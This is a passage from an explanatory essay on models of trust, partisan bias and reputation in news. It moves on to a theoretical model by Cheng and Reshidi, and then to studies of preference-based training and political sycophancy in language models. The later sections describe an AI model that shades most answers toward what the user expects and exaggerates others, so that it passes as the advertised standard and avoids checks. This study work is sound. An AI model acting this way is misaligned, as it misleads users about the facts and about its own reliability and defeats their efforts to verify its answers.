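If b really is zero, her trust equals α, the source's true accuracy. This holds even if a is tiny, because noise, unlike bias, averages out over many stories.

The formula holds when b is no larger than a and the sizes of α and β add up to no more than 1. Otherwise she might see correlations that she can't explain with her view of the world.

### Why a small bias matters so much

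Suppose a right-leaning reader has a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. When she reasons on her own about whether the true figure is above or below expectations, she is right about 56% of the time. She reaches the conservative answer about 53% of the time, so her bias is small.

For each source, the table shows how often her reasoning and the source fall on the same side of expectations, how much she trusts the source, and how much a left-leaning reader with b = −0.1 trusts it.

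| Source | Accuracy α | Bias β | Same side as the right-leaning reader, per 1,000 stories | Her trust | Left-leaning reader's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect source | 1 | 0 | 564 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neutral paper | 0.7 | 0 | 545 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Right-leaning paper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 548 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Left-leaning paper | 0.5 | −0.5 | 516 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Conservative mouthpiece | 0 | 1 | 532 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

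A source with no information and no political slant would agree with her on 500 of 1,000 stories, and a perfectly accurate one would agree on only 564. That difference is only 64 stories, so she has to treat small differences in agreement as large differences in quality. Her bias adds a few agreements with the right-leaning paper, enough for her to trust it more than a more accurate neutral paper. She gives even the mouthpiece, whose reports are unrelated to the truth, a trust of 0.50.

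Dividing by the reader's accuracy, a, magnifies her bias, b. With b fixed at 0.1, a right-leaning reader whose accuracy is 0.5 gives the right-leaning paper a trust of 0.60, less than the 0.70 she gives the neutral paper. If her accuracy is 0.1, she trusts the right-leaning paper completely, while a left-leaning reader with the same accuracy and an equally strong bias doesn't trust it at all. Doubling a reader's accuracy reduces the distortion as much as halving her bias does.

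Misplaced trust makes the reader worse informed. She moves her estimate of each fact in proportion to her trust in the source, so she expects the right-leaning paper to remove 56% of her squared error. It removes only 19%, while the neutral paper would have removed 49%.

These results describe the long run, which may take a very long time to reach. The low accuracy that magnifies her bias also makes agreement a poor guide to quality over a short period. With a = 0.2, the standard error of her trust is about 0.5 after 100 stories from a source and 0.1 after 2,500. She would need about 800 stories from each paper to tell the right-leaning one from the left-leaning one with any confidence, and about 80,000 from each to place the right-leaning one above the neutral one. Until then, her trust depends largely on her initial opinion of the papers. Gentzkow and colleagues also found in simulations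 that learning is slower when the reader's reasoning is noisier.

*The Expert and The Charlatan*, by Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people were paid to pick the more accurate of two computerised advisers on economic policy. They overwhelmingly picked the one designed to give popular answers.

### Why neutral sources look hostile

So far, the reader has not known which position is the conservative one. If she does know, she notices that her reasoning has a correlation of 0.1 with it. She believes that her reasoning reflects only the truth and noise, and that its correlation with the truth is 0.2, so she concludes that the truth has a correlation of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 with the conservative position. She now expects conservatives to be closer to the truth on a new issue, although neither side has been right more often.

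Her trust in each source stays the same, but she can now form a view of its bias. She thinks the truth favours the conservative position, so a neutral paper, whose reports don't, seems to her to lean left. In the example, she puts the neutral paper's bias at −0.40, the right-leaning paper's at only 0.14 instead of 0.5, and the left-leaning paper's at −0.72 instead of −0.5. She therefore sees the neutral paper as much more biased than the right-leaning one.

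People can misjudge each other in a similar way. In an extension of the model, a right-leaning official makes the decision she thinks is best. A left-leaning observer believes he is impartial and assumes that she is too, so he thinks she must see the facts as he does. He can then explain her decision only by an ulterior motive. Gentzkow and colleagues show that both sides may then spend resources fighting for power, even though they want the same outcome.

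Distrust across party lines is common. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) found that only 10 of the news outlets it asked about, or 21%, have more trust than distrust among both Democrats and Republicans. One is the Weather Channel, and many of the others are known for business news. Readers may reason about these subjects with less political bias, which is how the model would explain this trust, but they may also find the reports easier to check.

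### How bias produces overconfidence

Suppose the neutral paper's accuracy is 0.9. The right-leaning reader then sees a pattern that should be impossible. The conservative position accounts for 1% of the variation in her reasoning, and the paper's reports account for another 3.24%. In her view, only the truth could link her reasoning to either of them, so it must account for at least 4.24% of the variation. But her reasoning's accuracy of 0.2 means the truth accounts for only 4%.

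Because the reader has ruled out being biased, she resolves the contradiction by deciding that she is a better judge than she thought, with an accuracy of at least √0.0424, or 0.206. A more accurate source would make her more overconfident, and a perfectly accurate one would raise her estimate to at least 0.224.

The increase is small here because her accuracy is twice her bias. If her accuracy were 0.05 and her bias still 0.1, a perfect source would raise her estimate of her own accuracy to at least 0.11, more than double its true value. In the model, unbiased readers need not become overconfident, and no reader becomes underconfident.

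Overconfidence also limits the distortion in trust. A reader can't tell from a weak correlation whether she is a poor judge reading a good paper or a good judge reading a poor one. If she were convinced from the start that her accuracy was 0.8, her trust would be about 0.18 in the neutral paper in the table and about 0.19 in the right-leaning one. She would still slightly prefer the partisan paper, but neither could change her beliefs much. The largest distortions occur only when a reader is modest about her ability and certain that she is unbiased.

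### Reading more widely

In the model, having people read sources from both sides can reduce disagreement between left-leaning and right-leaning readers, leave it unchanged or increase it.

Suppose there are three papers, none of which makes random errors. One is perfectly accurate, one leans left, and one leans right by the same amount. Readers have the same a and b as before, and the least overconfidence consistent with the evidence. Disagreement is the average squared gap between the two groups' estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

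| Bias of the two partisan papers | Accuracy of the partisan papers | Disagreement, each reader picks one paper | Disagreement, everyone reads all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.20 |

When the partisan newspapers are only moderately partisan, readers who pick one paper choose the one on their own side, and reading all three makes them more moderate. When the partisan papers are extreme, left-leaning and right-leaning readers who pick one both prefer the accurate paper and end up agreeing with each other. But if they read all three, right-leaning readers treat the accurate paper as slightly left-wing and correct for this with some of what the right-wing paper reports, while left-leaning readers do the opposite.

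A reader who reads all three can combine them in whatever way best fits her reasoning. In this example, her estimate becomes 0.89 times the truth plus 0.45 times her own side's position, whichever partisan papers are available. Gentzkow and colleagues show that the same happens when she has very many noisy sources with varied biases.

Wider reading narrows the differences in a reader's trust in her sources if her initial beliefs about her own accuracy and about theirs are independent. But small differences in trust can still leave her with a biased estimate. This may help explain why partisans who read a lot of hostile news, as they did on Gallup and Knight's website, still rate it poorly.

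Hörner and Onuchic find a related inequality among people trying to tell an expert from a quack. Those who already have more precise information are more likely to identify the expert and learn the truth from her. Giving everyone the same competing sources may therefore widen the gap between well-informed and badly informed people.

### When outlets compete for trust

Gentzkow and colleagues also let outlets choose their accuracy and bias. The audience includes unbiased readers and equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning readers. Each reader picks the source she trusts most. An outlet earns more per reader when its readers trust it more, although each increase in trust adds less revenue than the last.

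A monopolist chooses perfect accuracy and no bias. If it leaned right, it would gain some trust among right-leaning readers but lose at least as much among left-leaning ones, and it would also lose trust among unbiased readers. All readers see the same reports and trust them, if anything, too little, and left-leaning and right-leaning readers don't disagree.

If entry is cheap and there are enough potential competitors, one neutral and two partisan types of outlet appear. The partisan outlets choose the mix of accuracy and bias that earns the most trust from their readers. In the example, the right-leaning reader's outlet chooses an accuracy of 0.89 and a bias of 0.45. She trusts it completely, while her trust in a perfectly accurate monopolist would be 0.89. Compared with the monopolist, the partisan outlets raise her remaining squared error from about 1% to about 21% of what it would be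 with no news, and raise disagreement between the two groups from 0 to 0.20. Disagreement is at least 0.5 when readers' bias is as large as their accuracy.

The result resembles the segmented equilibrium of the 2006 model, except that a neutral outlet survives to serve the unbiased readers. Competition doesn't correct the partisan outlets because no rival can reveal the truth. A neutral competitor can only publish another report, which partisan readers judge by their own reasoning.

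Readers in this market also learn about an outlet from its reports alone, without considering that it chose its bias to win their trust. In the 2006 model, readers know how often normal outlets slant and allow for it. A reader with that knowledge might be more suspicious of an outlet that closely matched her views.

### A reader who never doubts her own fairness

The theory's weakest point is its assumption that the reader is certain she is unbiased. Most people will admit to some prejudice, and we might expect someone who has read thousands of stories to notice that her reasoning keeps favouring one party.

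Gentzkow and colleagues argue that a reader needs at least one source she doesn't doubt in order to judge the others. Suppose she has only newspapers to go on, and five of them usually agree. They might all be right or all be wrong in the same way. Without something she trusts to compare them with, she can never rule out that any particular paper is perfectly accurate, worthless or the exact reverse of the truth. The source she trusts could be her own reasoning, her mother's opinion, the Bible, what scientists say or a newspaper she has always trusted completely.

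They also cite psychological evidence that people often don't notice their own biases or underestimate them. This supports the idea that readers make too little allowance for bias, but it doesn't show that they make none.

An appendix gives a partial answer to the objection. Suppose that the reader believes she has a bias b*, which may differ from her true bias b. Her trust in a source becomes

α + (bβ − b*β̂)/a,

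where β̂ is her estimate of the source's bias. If b* is small enough, a right-leaning reader still trusts a source more the further it leans right, for any given accuracy. But this reader is certain that her bias is exactly b*. The proof doesn't cover someone who is unsure how biased she is and tries to find out.

If such a reader's reasoning has a correlation of 0.1 with the conservative position, she might have a bias of 0.1, or she might be unbiased and the truth might favour conservatives. More stories of the same kind won't settle which explanation is correct, so her conclusion would depend on how likely she thought each one at the start. Some self-doubt should therefore reduce the distortion, but might not remove it.

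Verification would help more, because a reader could compare the reports with the truth directly. But it may have to be very frequent if people also learn from one another. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes simulated groups whose members come to trust advisers who agree with them. In a simulation without noise, when members were more likely to consult advisers they trusted, small shared biases could persist even though members learned the right answer 80% of the time.

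### Disagreement without political bias

Readers' beliefs can also diverge without any political bias. In Hsiaw and Cheng's *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement* (2016), people make the double-counting mistake described earlier, which Hsiaw and Cheng call pre-screening.

Suppose a reader has no view on the tax cut and hears from two experts. Each has a 30% chance of being high-quality, like the newspapers in the running example. The first expert tells her the tax cut worked, and she becomes 86% sure that it did. The second tells her it failed. A careful reader would return to 50%. But a reader who first lowers her trust in the second expert for contradicting her, and never reconsiders her trust in the first expert, ends up at 55%. If she had heard the experts in the opposite order, she would have ended up at 45%.

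Hsiaw and Cheng show that first impressions of this kind can create lasting disagreement between people who began with the same beliefs and received the same information. Readers in their model can become overconfident too. Gentzkow and colleagues point out that this mechanism, unlike their own, doesn't magnify a small bias.

Differences in belief between people can have a similar effect. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) models people who share evidence. Each person's confidence that reported evidence is real depends on how far the reporter's beliefs are from her own. She treats her own evidence as certain, much as the biased reader treats her own reasoning as fair.

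*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) goes further and shows that two readers who make no mistakes in reasoning can disagree permanently if they are even very slightly unsure how reliable the evidence is. If both knew its reliability exactly, they would eventually agree, whatever they believed at first.

Suppose Ann and Beth read an endless stream of reports on whether a tax cut worked. Ann is 99% sure that the reports are right between 79.5% and 80.5% of the time, and Beth is 99% sure that they are right between 81.5% and 82.5% of the time. Each leaves a 1% chance that the reports are uninformative. At the start, Ann thinks there is a one-third chance that the tax cut worked, and Beth thinks there is a two-thirds chance.

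In the long run, 80% of the reports say that it worked. Ann expected exactly this if it worked, so she becomes almost certain that it did. Beth expected about 82% if it worked and 18% if it failed. With so many reports, she can't put the difference down to chance, so she concludes that the reports are uninformative and stays at two-thirds. If the figure had been 82%, Beth would have become almost certain and Ann would have stayed at one-third.

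Before reading anything, each woman is nearly certain that she will learn the truth and the other will not. Reducing their doubts doesn't make them agree, and neither does narrowing the difference between their estimates of reliability, however small it becomes, as long as their ranges don't overlap.

A reader may stop trusting evidence as more of it accumulates. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Finding radioactive residue at three sites would be damning, but finding it at every site in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty.

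The result depends on the kind of doubt readers have. In one broad class of models, disagreement persists when the readers' doubts have thick tails, meaning that they don't treat surprising levels of reliability as extremely improbable. If those probabilities fall quickly, as in a normal distribution, a little doubt produces only a little disagreement. Even where disagreement persists, two readers with small enough doubts will first nearly agree for a long time, because a moderate number of reports can't reveal the fine differences that later divide them.

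## When looking accurate means exaggerating, and when it means agreeing

A newspaper in the 2006 model can report only that the tax cut worked or that it failed. If it could print a probability instead, with readers' prior at 75% and evidence that is right 80% of the time, an honest normal outlet would put the chance that the tax cut worked at 92% after evidence that it worked and 43% after evidence that it failed. A high-quality outlet would print 100% or 0%, so readers could recognise the normal outlet from either of its reports. To pass for a high-quality outlet, it would have to feign certainty. It would face the original choice between agreeing and disagreeing with readers only if it did so.

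A source that feigns certainty in this way exaggerates, meaning it reports an estimate farther from the reader's prior than its own best estimate.

### Why better evidence makes for bolder estimates

The same thing happens with quantities. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant how large her tax bill will be. She expects about $10,000, give or take $1,000 (the standard deviation of a normal distribution). The assistant has evidence that points to some other figure, and its best estimate lies between the two, at a distance from $10,000 of

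w × (evidence − $10,000).

The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the evidence is more precise. It equals the share of her initial uncertainty, measured as variance, that the evidence removes.

If the evidence points to $12,000, an honest assistant with w = 0.97 answers $11,940, while one with w = 0.3 answers $10,600. Over many such questions, the stronger assistant's answers fall more than $1,000 from her expectation 31% of the time, compared with 7% for the weaker one. An answer far from her expectation is therefore evidence that she has the stronger assistant. If she starts out 50% sure that she does, an answer of exactly $10,000 should lower that to 36%, and an answer of $11,000 should raise it to 64%.

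Agreement was a good sign in the 2006 model because an outlet that names a state passes on its raw signal, mistakes included, and mistakes tend to contradict a well-founded prior. The same would be true here if assistants passed on their evidence unadjusted. The weaker assistant's evidence has a standard deviation of about $1,830 around her expectation, compared with $1,015 for the stronger one's, so an answer far from her expectation would suggest a poor source. Whether agreement counts for or against a source therefore depends on whether it reports raw evidence or an adjusted estimate.

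### Forecasters who do not know how good they are

A source can set out to look bold only if it knows that its evidence is weak. Economic forecasters may not know whether theirs is. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models forecasters who want the market to think they are talented but know no more about their talent than the market does. In this model, the market always learns the truth afterwards, so μ is 1.

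Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, a forecaster's private evidence points to 4%, and evidence like hers typically deserves a weight of one half. Her honest forecast is 3%. A market that expects honesty will infer that her evidence pointed to 4%, and judge her by how far 4% is from actual growth. But she expects growth of about 3%, so her evidence will probably look a point off. She would look better informed if the market thought her evidence had pointed to 3%, so she forecasts 2.5%. In general, if her evidence deserves a weight of w, she gives it a weight of w².

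The trick fails once the market expects it. Forecasters still can't reveal everything they know in equilibrium, so their reports are vaguer. In the simplest informative equilibrium, the forecaster reveals only whether her evidence lies above or below the general expectation. If the prior has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the market infers a forecast of 2.56% or 1.44%. These forecasts are unbiased, but they remove only 32% of the market's initial squared error, compared with 50% for honest forecasts.

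In the 2006 media model, by contrast, the outlet is honest when its report is certain to be checked. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, trace this honesty to the small number of possible signals. With two states and two signals, a source whose unwelcome signal outweighs the prior does better by a clear margin if it reports that signal. When evidence varies continuously, the margin disappears, because a source can always shift its report slightly. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty is then impossible except for special combinations of prior beliefs, evidence and ways of valuing reputation. The exceptions include evidence that is either perfect or worthless, and an audience with no prior expectation.

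If the forecaster does know her own ability, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the direction of the distortion depends on what the audience thinks it is hearing. If it expects her raw evidence, she still leans toward the prior, though less so the more able she is. If it expects her best estimate, she exaggerates how far that estimate is from the prior, because more able forecasters' best estimates are farther from it. Forecasters who know their own ability also convey some information in cases where a strong prior would otherwise keep them from conveying any, because the best-informed experts are confident enough to contradict the audience no matter how sure it is.

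Prizes for accuracy also encourage exaggeration. Winning with an unusual figure is worth more than winning with one near the consensus, because fewer forecasters share the prize. In a large winner-take-all contest, the forecaster in the growth example would raise the weight on her evidence from 0.5 to 0.62 and predict 3.24%. Rivalry over reputation need not have this effect. If forecasters' errors are independent, a forecaster who cares about both her own expected reputation and her rivals' makes the same report she would make without rivals.

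The field evidence that Ottaviani and Sørensen review points mostly to exaggeration. When stock analysts' earnings forecasts depart from what public information suggested, they tend to go too far. Older economic forecasters stray farther from the consensus than younger ones, as we would expect if people learn how good they are. But contests between forecasters could explain the analysts' behaviour just as well, and some economists doubt that the earlier tests were powerful enough to establish any bias, because forecasters' errors are correlated. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) later combined reputation, contests and partisan bias in one framework that economists can fit to data.

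Honest best estimates always vary less than the outcomes they predict, so this pattern in a source's forecasts does not by itself show conformity. A source conforms when its report lies closer to the prior than its own best estimate does, and outsiders rarely know what that estimate was.

### A test with blue and orange balls

*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment using balls with a visible shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. In an informative urn, shell and core always matched. In an uninformative urn, the shell's colour revealed nothing about the core. A reporter saw the shell of one ball without knowing which urn it came from, and reported a colour to an evaluator. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the urn was informative. Reporters earned more the higher that estimate was,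 and evaluators earned more for accurate estimates. Reporters could report an orange shell as blue, but could not report a blue shell as orange.

When six in ten cores were blue, a reporter who saw an orange shell should have put the chance of an orange core at 67%, so honest reporting could be an equilibrium. When eight in ten were blue, the core was probably blue (57%) even if the shell was orange, and the only equilibrium was to report blue every time.

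The 94 participants moved in the predicted direction. Once they had some experience, reporters chose to be honest 37% of the time under the stronger prior and only 49% under the milder one, where honesty could have been stable. The theory allows for the 41% of reporters who mostly misreported under both priors, because always reporting blue is an equilibrium under the milder prior too. It also fits the 15% who switched from honesty to misreporting as the prior grew stronger. The 30% who were mostly honest under both priors don't fit the theory, and may have disliked lying.

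Reporters' doubts about whether evaluators would believe them seem to explain part of this. Meloso and colleagues ran another version in which 47 new reporters faced computers programmed to trust every report. Honesty rose to about 66% under the milder prior but hardly changed under the stronger one. Human evaluators also judged inaccurate reports too harshly, which made lying less attractive than it would have been with perfectly rational evaluators. When a reporter said blue and the core was orange under the stronger prior, evaluators put the chance of an informative urn at 30% on average. Given how often reporters misreported, 44% would have been right.

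This is decent evidence that, when sources who care about their reputation can only name one of two states, a strong prior makes them more likely to name the one it favors. Participants in the experiment couldn't exaggerate, because they couldn't report a number.

### An assistant that is weaker than advertised

Cheng and Reshidi study a source that reports numbers and whose owner knows how good it is. An AI company advertises how well its model performs on some tasks, and a user wants to know whether the model is equally reliable on hers. If it is, a case they call the advertised standard, the model has weight w_H and honestly reports its best estimate. If it isn't, the model has a lower weight w_L, and the company decides how the model turns its best estimate into an answer.

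The company sets this reporting policy in advance, as it might when training the model, and the user knows the policy. A higher best estimate must always produce a higher answer. The user and the company share a prior, which represents what the user has told the assistant she thinks.

The company wants the user to be as confident as possible that she has the advertised standard, and it gains nothing directly from agreeing with her. Specifically, it maximises her expected log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability she gives to the standard to the probability she gives to the weaker model. Cheng and Reshidi reason that a user who asks many questions gathers evidence about the model and leaves once she is sure enough that it falls short.

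Let T be the distance from the user's expectation to the model's best estimate, r(T) the distance to its answer, and α(d) the probability that she checks an answer at distance d. A check reveals the truth. The company then minimises a loss with three parts:

D(answers, standard) + D₀ · E[α(|r(T)|)] + E[α(|r(T)|) · (r(T) − T)²] / 2v_H.

- The first part is what the answers give away without any check. It is the relative entropy between the distribution of the model's answers and that of the standard's, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.
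- The second part is what checks reveal about the model's weaker evidence. Even honest answers from a weaker model land farther from the truth, and D₀ is the average fall in log odds each time the user checks one.
- The third part is what checks reveal about distortion. Here v_H is the variance of the standard's own errors, so the more accurate the standard is, the more a distorted answer stands out.

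D₀ depends on how much uncertainty each source leaves:

D₀ = ½(R − 1 − ln R), where R = (1 − w_L)/(1 − w_H).

In Cheng and Reshidi's numerical example, w_L is 0.3 and w_H is 0.97. In the tax-bill case, these values give the standard's errors a standard deviation of about $170 and the weaker model's about $840. The standard would almost never be off by $840, so D₀ is large, about 9.6. An unchecked honest answer lowers the user's log odds by only 0.24 on average. A check lowers them by a further 9.6, which divides the odds by nearly 15,000.

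Suppose first that the user checks a constant share a of all answers. The second part of the loss is then the same under every policy, and the company just weighs resemblance to the standard against the distortion that checks reveal. Theorem 1 in the paper states that the best policy multiplies every distance T by the same factor k, and that k is always above 1. It solves

1/k − (w_L/w_H)k = a · w_L(k − 1)/(1 − w_H).

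| Share of answers checked | Stretch k | Answer when the best estimate is $10,500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | $10,900 |
| A quarter | 1.19 | $10,595 |
| All | 1.06 | $10,531 |

With no checks, the exaggerated answers have the same distribution as the standard's, and the user learns nothing about the model however long she uses it. More checking reduces the exaggeration but can't eliminate it, because an honest model always benefits from exaggerating slightly. For a small exaggeration, the gain in resemblance to the standard is proportional to its size, while the penalty when a check exposes it grows with the square of its size.

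### Why checking the surprises reverses this

A user might accept an answer that matches her expectation and check one that surprises her. In the example, she checks with probability 0.25(1 − e^(−10d²)), where d is the answer's distance from her expectation in thousands of dollars. She checks about 2% of answers that are $100 away, 15% at $300, 23% at $500, and close to 25% beyond that.

The company still can't stop a check from doing damage, but it can now make checks rarer by keeping answers close to what she expects. Suppose the model's best estimate is $10,300 and the company considers shading a few such answers to $10,200. Shading lowers the chance of a check from 15% to 8%, which avoids a loss of about 0.63 in log odds. If she does check, the answer is $100 farther from the best estimate, which loses the company about 0.01 on average. The shaded answers also make the model look a little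 more timid than the standard, which loses another 0.06. Overall, shading leaves the company about 0.56 better off.

When the best estimate is $11,000, the chance of a check has levelled off at a quarter, so shading to $10,900 gains almost nothing there, while the other two losses total about 0.26. Moving up to $11,100 instead gains about 0.20, so the model exaggerates, as it does under constant checking.

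Cheng and Reshidi computed the best policy for the whole range of estimates. It moves estimates toward the user's expectation if they are within about 1.4 standard deviations of it (a little under $800 in the tax example), and exaggerates how far the rest are from it. About 85% of the model's estimates fall within that distance, so most of its answers are closer to her view than its evidence warrants. This is sycophancy in the strict sense, even though the model isn't rewarded for agreeing with her.

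Two theorems generalise the example. Both use a target that the company would like its answers to match, which Cheng and Reshidi form by combining the first two parts of the loss. The target is the standard's distribution of answers, reweighted toward those that users seldom check. Under Theorem 2, every optimal policy is sycophantic for some estimates if the target places more answers within some distance of the user's expectation than honest reporting does. In the example, the target places about 2.4 times as many answers right at the user's expectation as an honest model would. Under constant checking, that ratio is only 0.56, and the model moves its answers outward.

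Theorem 2 can apply even when the user checks most of the answers she expects. With the same two weights, the model would still shade some estimates if she checked 90% of unsurprising answers and nearly all surprising ones, provided that her checking rate rose steeply enough in between.

Theorem 3 shows that sycophancy can cover any fixed range of estimates over which checking rises with surprise. If the advertised precision is high enough, every optimal policy shades every estimate in that range toward the user's expectation. As w_H approaches 1, the standard's answers land almost exactly on the truth, and a check of the weaker model becomes almost conclusive. The benefit of resembling the standard doesn't grow similarly, so the incentive to avoid checks eventually outweighs it. If checking starts to rise only at some distance from the user's expectation, the model exaggerates small surprises,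 shades medium ones and exaggerates large ones.

In other models, too, a source can benefit from avoiding tests of its accuracy. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez's outlets withhold scandals because silence attracts no inquiry. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), a decision-maker always follows advice to play safe, but follows risky advice more readily when the expert has a better reputation. She can judge the expert by the outcome only if she follows risky advice. Under some conditions, experts with better reputations therefore demand stronger evidence before recommending a risk, because she is more likely to act on their advice and expose a failure.

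### Differences between topics

Features of training, such as rewards for pleasing users, do not by themselves explain why sycophancy should be worse on some topics than on others. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the difference depends on the two weights. When an assistant is nearly as reliable on a topic as advertised, sycophancy almost disappears and slight exaggeration remains, because the incentive to imitate the standard shrinks with the gap between the weights, while the damage from a check shrinks with the square of the gap. Sycophancy also fades when the assistant knows next to nothing about the topic. Its honest estimates then all sit close to the user's expectation, so it has to spread them out to pass for a better assistant. Raising the advertised precision makes sycophancy more common. The size of the gap therefore predicts little unless we know which weight has changed.

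The theory also predicts that the model shades its answers more on the topic where its evidence is weaker, if advertised precision is very high and users on both topics respond to surprises in the same way, relative to how widely the model's honest answers vary. Shading is greater where (1 − w_L)/w_L is larger, and that ratio is 2.3 for a weight of 0.3 but 1 for a weight of 0.5. This is consistent with sycophancy fading when the model knows almost nothing, because the two results hold in different conditions. A high enough advertised precision makes shading worse on the weaker of any two given topics, but at any given precision, a weak enough model goes back to exaggerating. Nobody has measured where real assistants stand between these extremes, which makes the theory hard to refute.

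Cheng and Reshidi cite a 2026 benchmark by Çelebi and colleagues, in which models adopted a wrong answer from a self-described expert more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. This result fits the theory if models do elementary mathematics about as well as their makers claim, but an equally good explanation is that models defer more often when they are less sure.

### Can any pattern of checking keep the model honest?

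Cheng and Reshidi prove that none can. The result sounds bleaker than it is.

Honesty is optimal only if the threat of a check offsets the incentive to imitate the standard at every possible answer. The farther an answer lies from the user's expectation, the more likely the standard is to give it relative to an honest weaker model, and with normal distributions this likelihood ratio grows without limit. The threat is limited because a user can't check an answer with a probability above 1, so an honest model can lose at most D₀ from checking. The weaker model therefore gains by exaggerating at some answers far from her expectation.

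But that may be very far away. In the example, the two forces cancel if the user checks with probability 0.12d², where d is the answer's distance from her expectation in thousands of dollars. She would look up 3% of answers that are $500 away, 12% at $1,000 and 48% at $2,000. The schedule breaks down only at about $2,900, where the probability would have to exceed 1. The model's honest estimates have a standard deviation small enough that this is about 5.3 standard deviations away, and they would go beyond it about once in seven million answers. Honesty would not be exactly optimal under this schedule, but the company would gain practically nothing by departing from honesty.

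In practice, the user would have to know how weak the model might be to choose the right schedule. If w_L were 0.5, the right schedule would be about 0.075d². A user who applied the 0.12d² schedule to that model would check surprises too eagerly, and the model would shade its answers. People use an assistant on subjects where they can't judge its reliability, so few could choose the right schedule, even if they wanted to follow one.

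### What the users have to do and know

Cheng and Reshidi assume that the user checks surprising answers more, which may not be in her interest. Suppose she wants only an accurate estimate, thinks each type of model is equally likely and expects honest answers. An answer of $10,000 leaves her with a typical error of about $680. An answer of $11,000 leaves her with about $520, because it probably came from the better model. She should therefore check the *unsurprising* answers more. In an appendix, Cheng and Reshidi show that checking surprising answers more is rational only if the stakes rise with surprise fast enough to outweigh this effect, for example if her employer would blame her for a mistake only when it led her to depart from usual practice. The appendix assumes honest answers, so it doesn't show that she would still want to check surprising answers more once the company had adapted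 to her.

The assumption is easier to defend as a description of people, since Mahoney's expert reviewers and Taber and Lodge's participants both scrutinized unwelcome claims more closely. But a surprising claim isn't necessarily unwelcome, and nobody has measured how users' checking increases as claims get further from what they expect.

Whether the company commits to a policy matters less than whether users know about it. With constant checking, a company that chose each answer separately would choose the same stretch, as long as users expected it. Users who expect honesty fare worse. If they check a quarter of answers, the best stretch for the company rises from 1.19 to 1.41. If they check fewer than about 7%, there is no best stretch, because a bolder answer always makes a better impression.

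*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) contains a simpler model in which an assistant shifts its message toward the user's leaning and the user knows the average size of the shift. She corrects for the shift accurately on average, and advice brings users with opposite leanings closer together. Users who underestimate the shift converge less. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, a user who knows the policy still can't undo its effect, because she doesn't know which AI model she has. With no checks, she can't tell from an answer of $10,900 whether it is the standard model's best estimate or an exaggerated version of $10,500.

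The basic direction probably depends little on the assumption of a normal distribution. More informative evidence spreads out a source's best estimates under any distribution, so a weaker source has some reason to look bolder. The proof that honesty is never optimal relies more on normality, because it needs answers so extreme that the standard gives them vastly more often than an honest weaker model does. If answers had to fall within fixed limits, some checking schedule might make honesty exactly optimal.

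I have more doubt about the use of log odds. In the 2006 media model, an outlet that a check exposes loses its reputation, which limits the loss. Log odds have no lower bound, so the company's loss from a check can keep growing as the advertised precision rises, and the proof of Theorem 3 relies on this. If the company cared instead about the probability its users give to the standard, or about how many of them come back next month, its loss from any one check would be limited, and it is unclear whether sycophancy would still spread as it does in the theorem.

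## User approval as a training signal for AI assistants

In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the company gains nothing from agreement itself, and its assistant slants answers only to avoid scrutiny. Real developers also train their assistants on people's reactions to answers. A person who can't check an answer may approve of it because it matches what she already believes, and training then rewards agreement directly.

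### From outlets to assistants

Most parts of the 2006 media model have a counterpart in the training of an assistant.

| Media model | AI assistant |
|---|---|
| Reader | A user, or a paid rater who compares answers during training |
| Prior θ | The belief that the user states or implies, or the rater's own belief |
| Outlet | The developer, together with the training process |
| Signal | What the model's knowledge indicates about the question |
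| Reputation | Approval, such as a thumbs-up or a win in a comparison |
| Slant | Sycophancy |
| Verification μ | Scoring against a known answer, a software test or a proof checker |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses ratings to shape its models' behaviour. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, OpenAI rates the answer using reward signals, and it then adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

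People can't rate every answer that this takes, so developers usually train a second model to predict their choices. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The second model, called a reward model or preference model, gives each answer a score r that fits these choices:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and a lead of 0.2 corresponds to winning 55% of the time.

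The media model depends on an editor who understands how readers reason and cares more about reputation than honesty. In training, raters only have to pick agreeable answers slightly more often for the process to make those answers more likely, even if the developer wants only accuracy and the assistant has no plan to please anyone.

A rating also differs from a reputation because it is based on a single question. Readers in the 2006 model would grow suspicious of an outlet that never contradicted them, but a rater comparing two answers to one question can't tell whether an assistant always agrees with users.

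Users often tell an assistant what they believe, while an editor has to guess what readers believe. Cheng and Reshidi illustrate this with two conversations about intermittent fasting. The assistant tells a user who expects benefits that the evidence is encouraging, and tells one who suspects a fad that the case looks weak.

A newspaper cannot agree with all its readers in a single article when their beliefs differ, so a mixed readership limits how far it slants. This limit does not apply to an assistant, because it answers each user separately and can agree with all of them.

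Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested 13 models on 450 American policy dilemmas. Each prompt described an event with evidence for both sides. Some versions added a first-person opinion, a political profile of the user, or both. Either addition could shift a model's commentary, though a model that responded strongly to opinions did not necessarily respond strongly to profiles. When a prompt included both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. The profile contained no argument about the policy, so a model could use it only by guessing what such a person would think.

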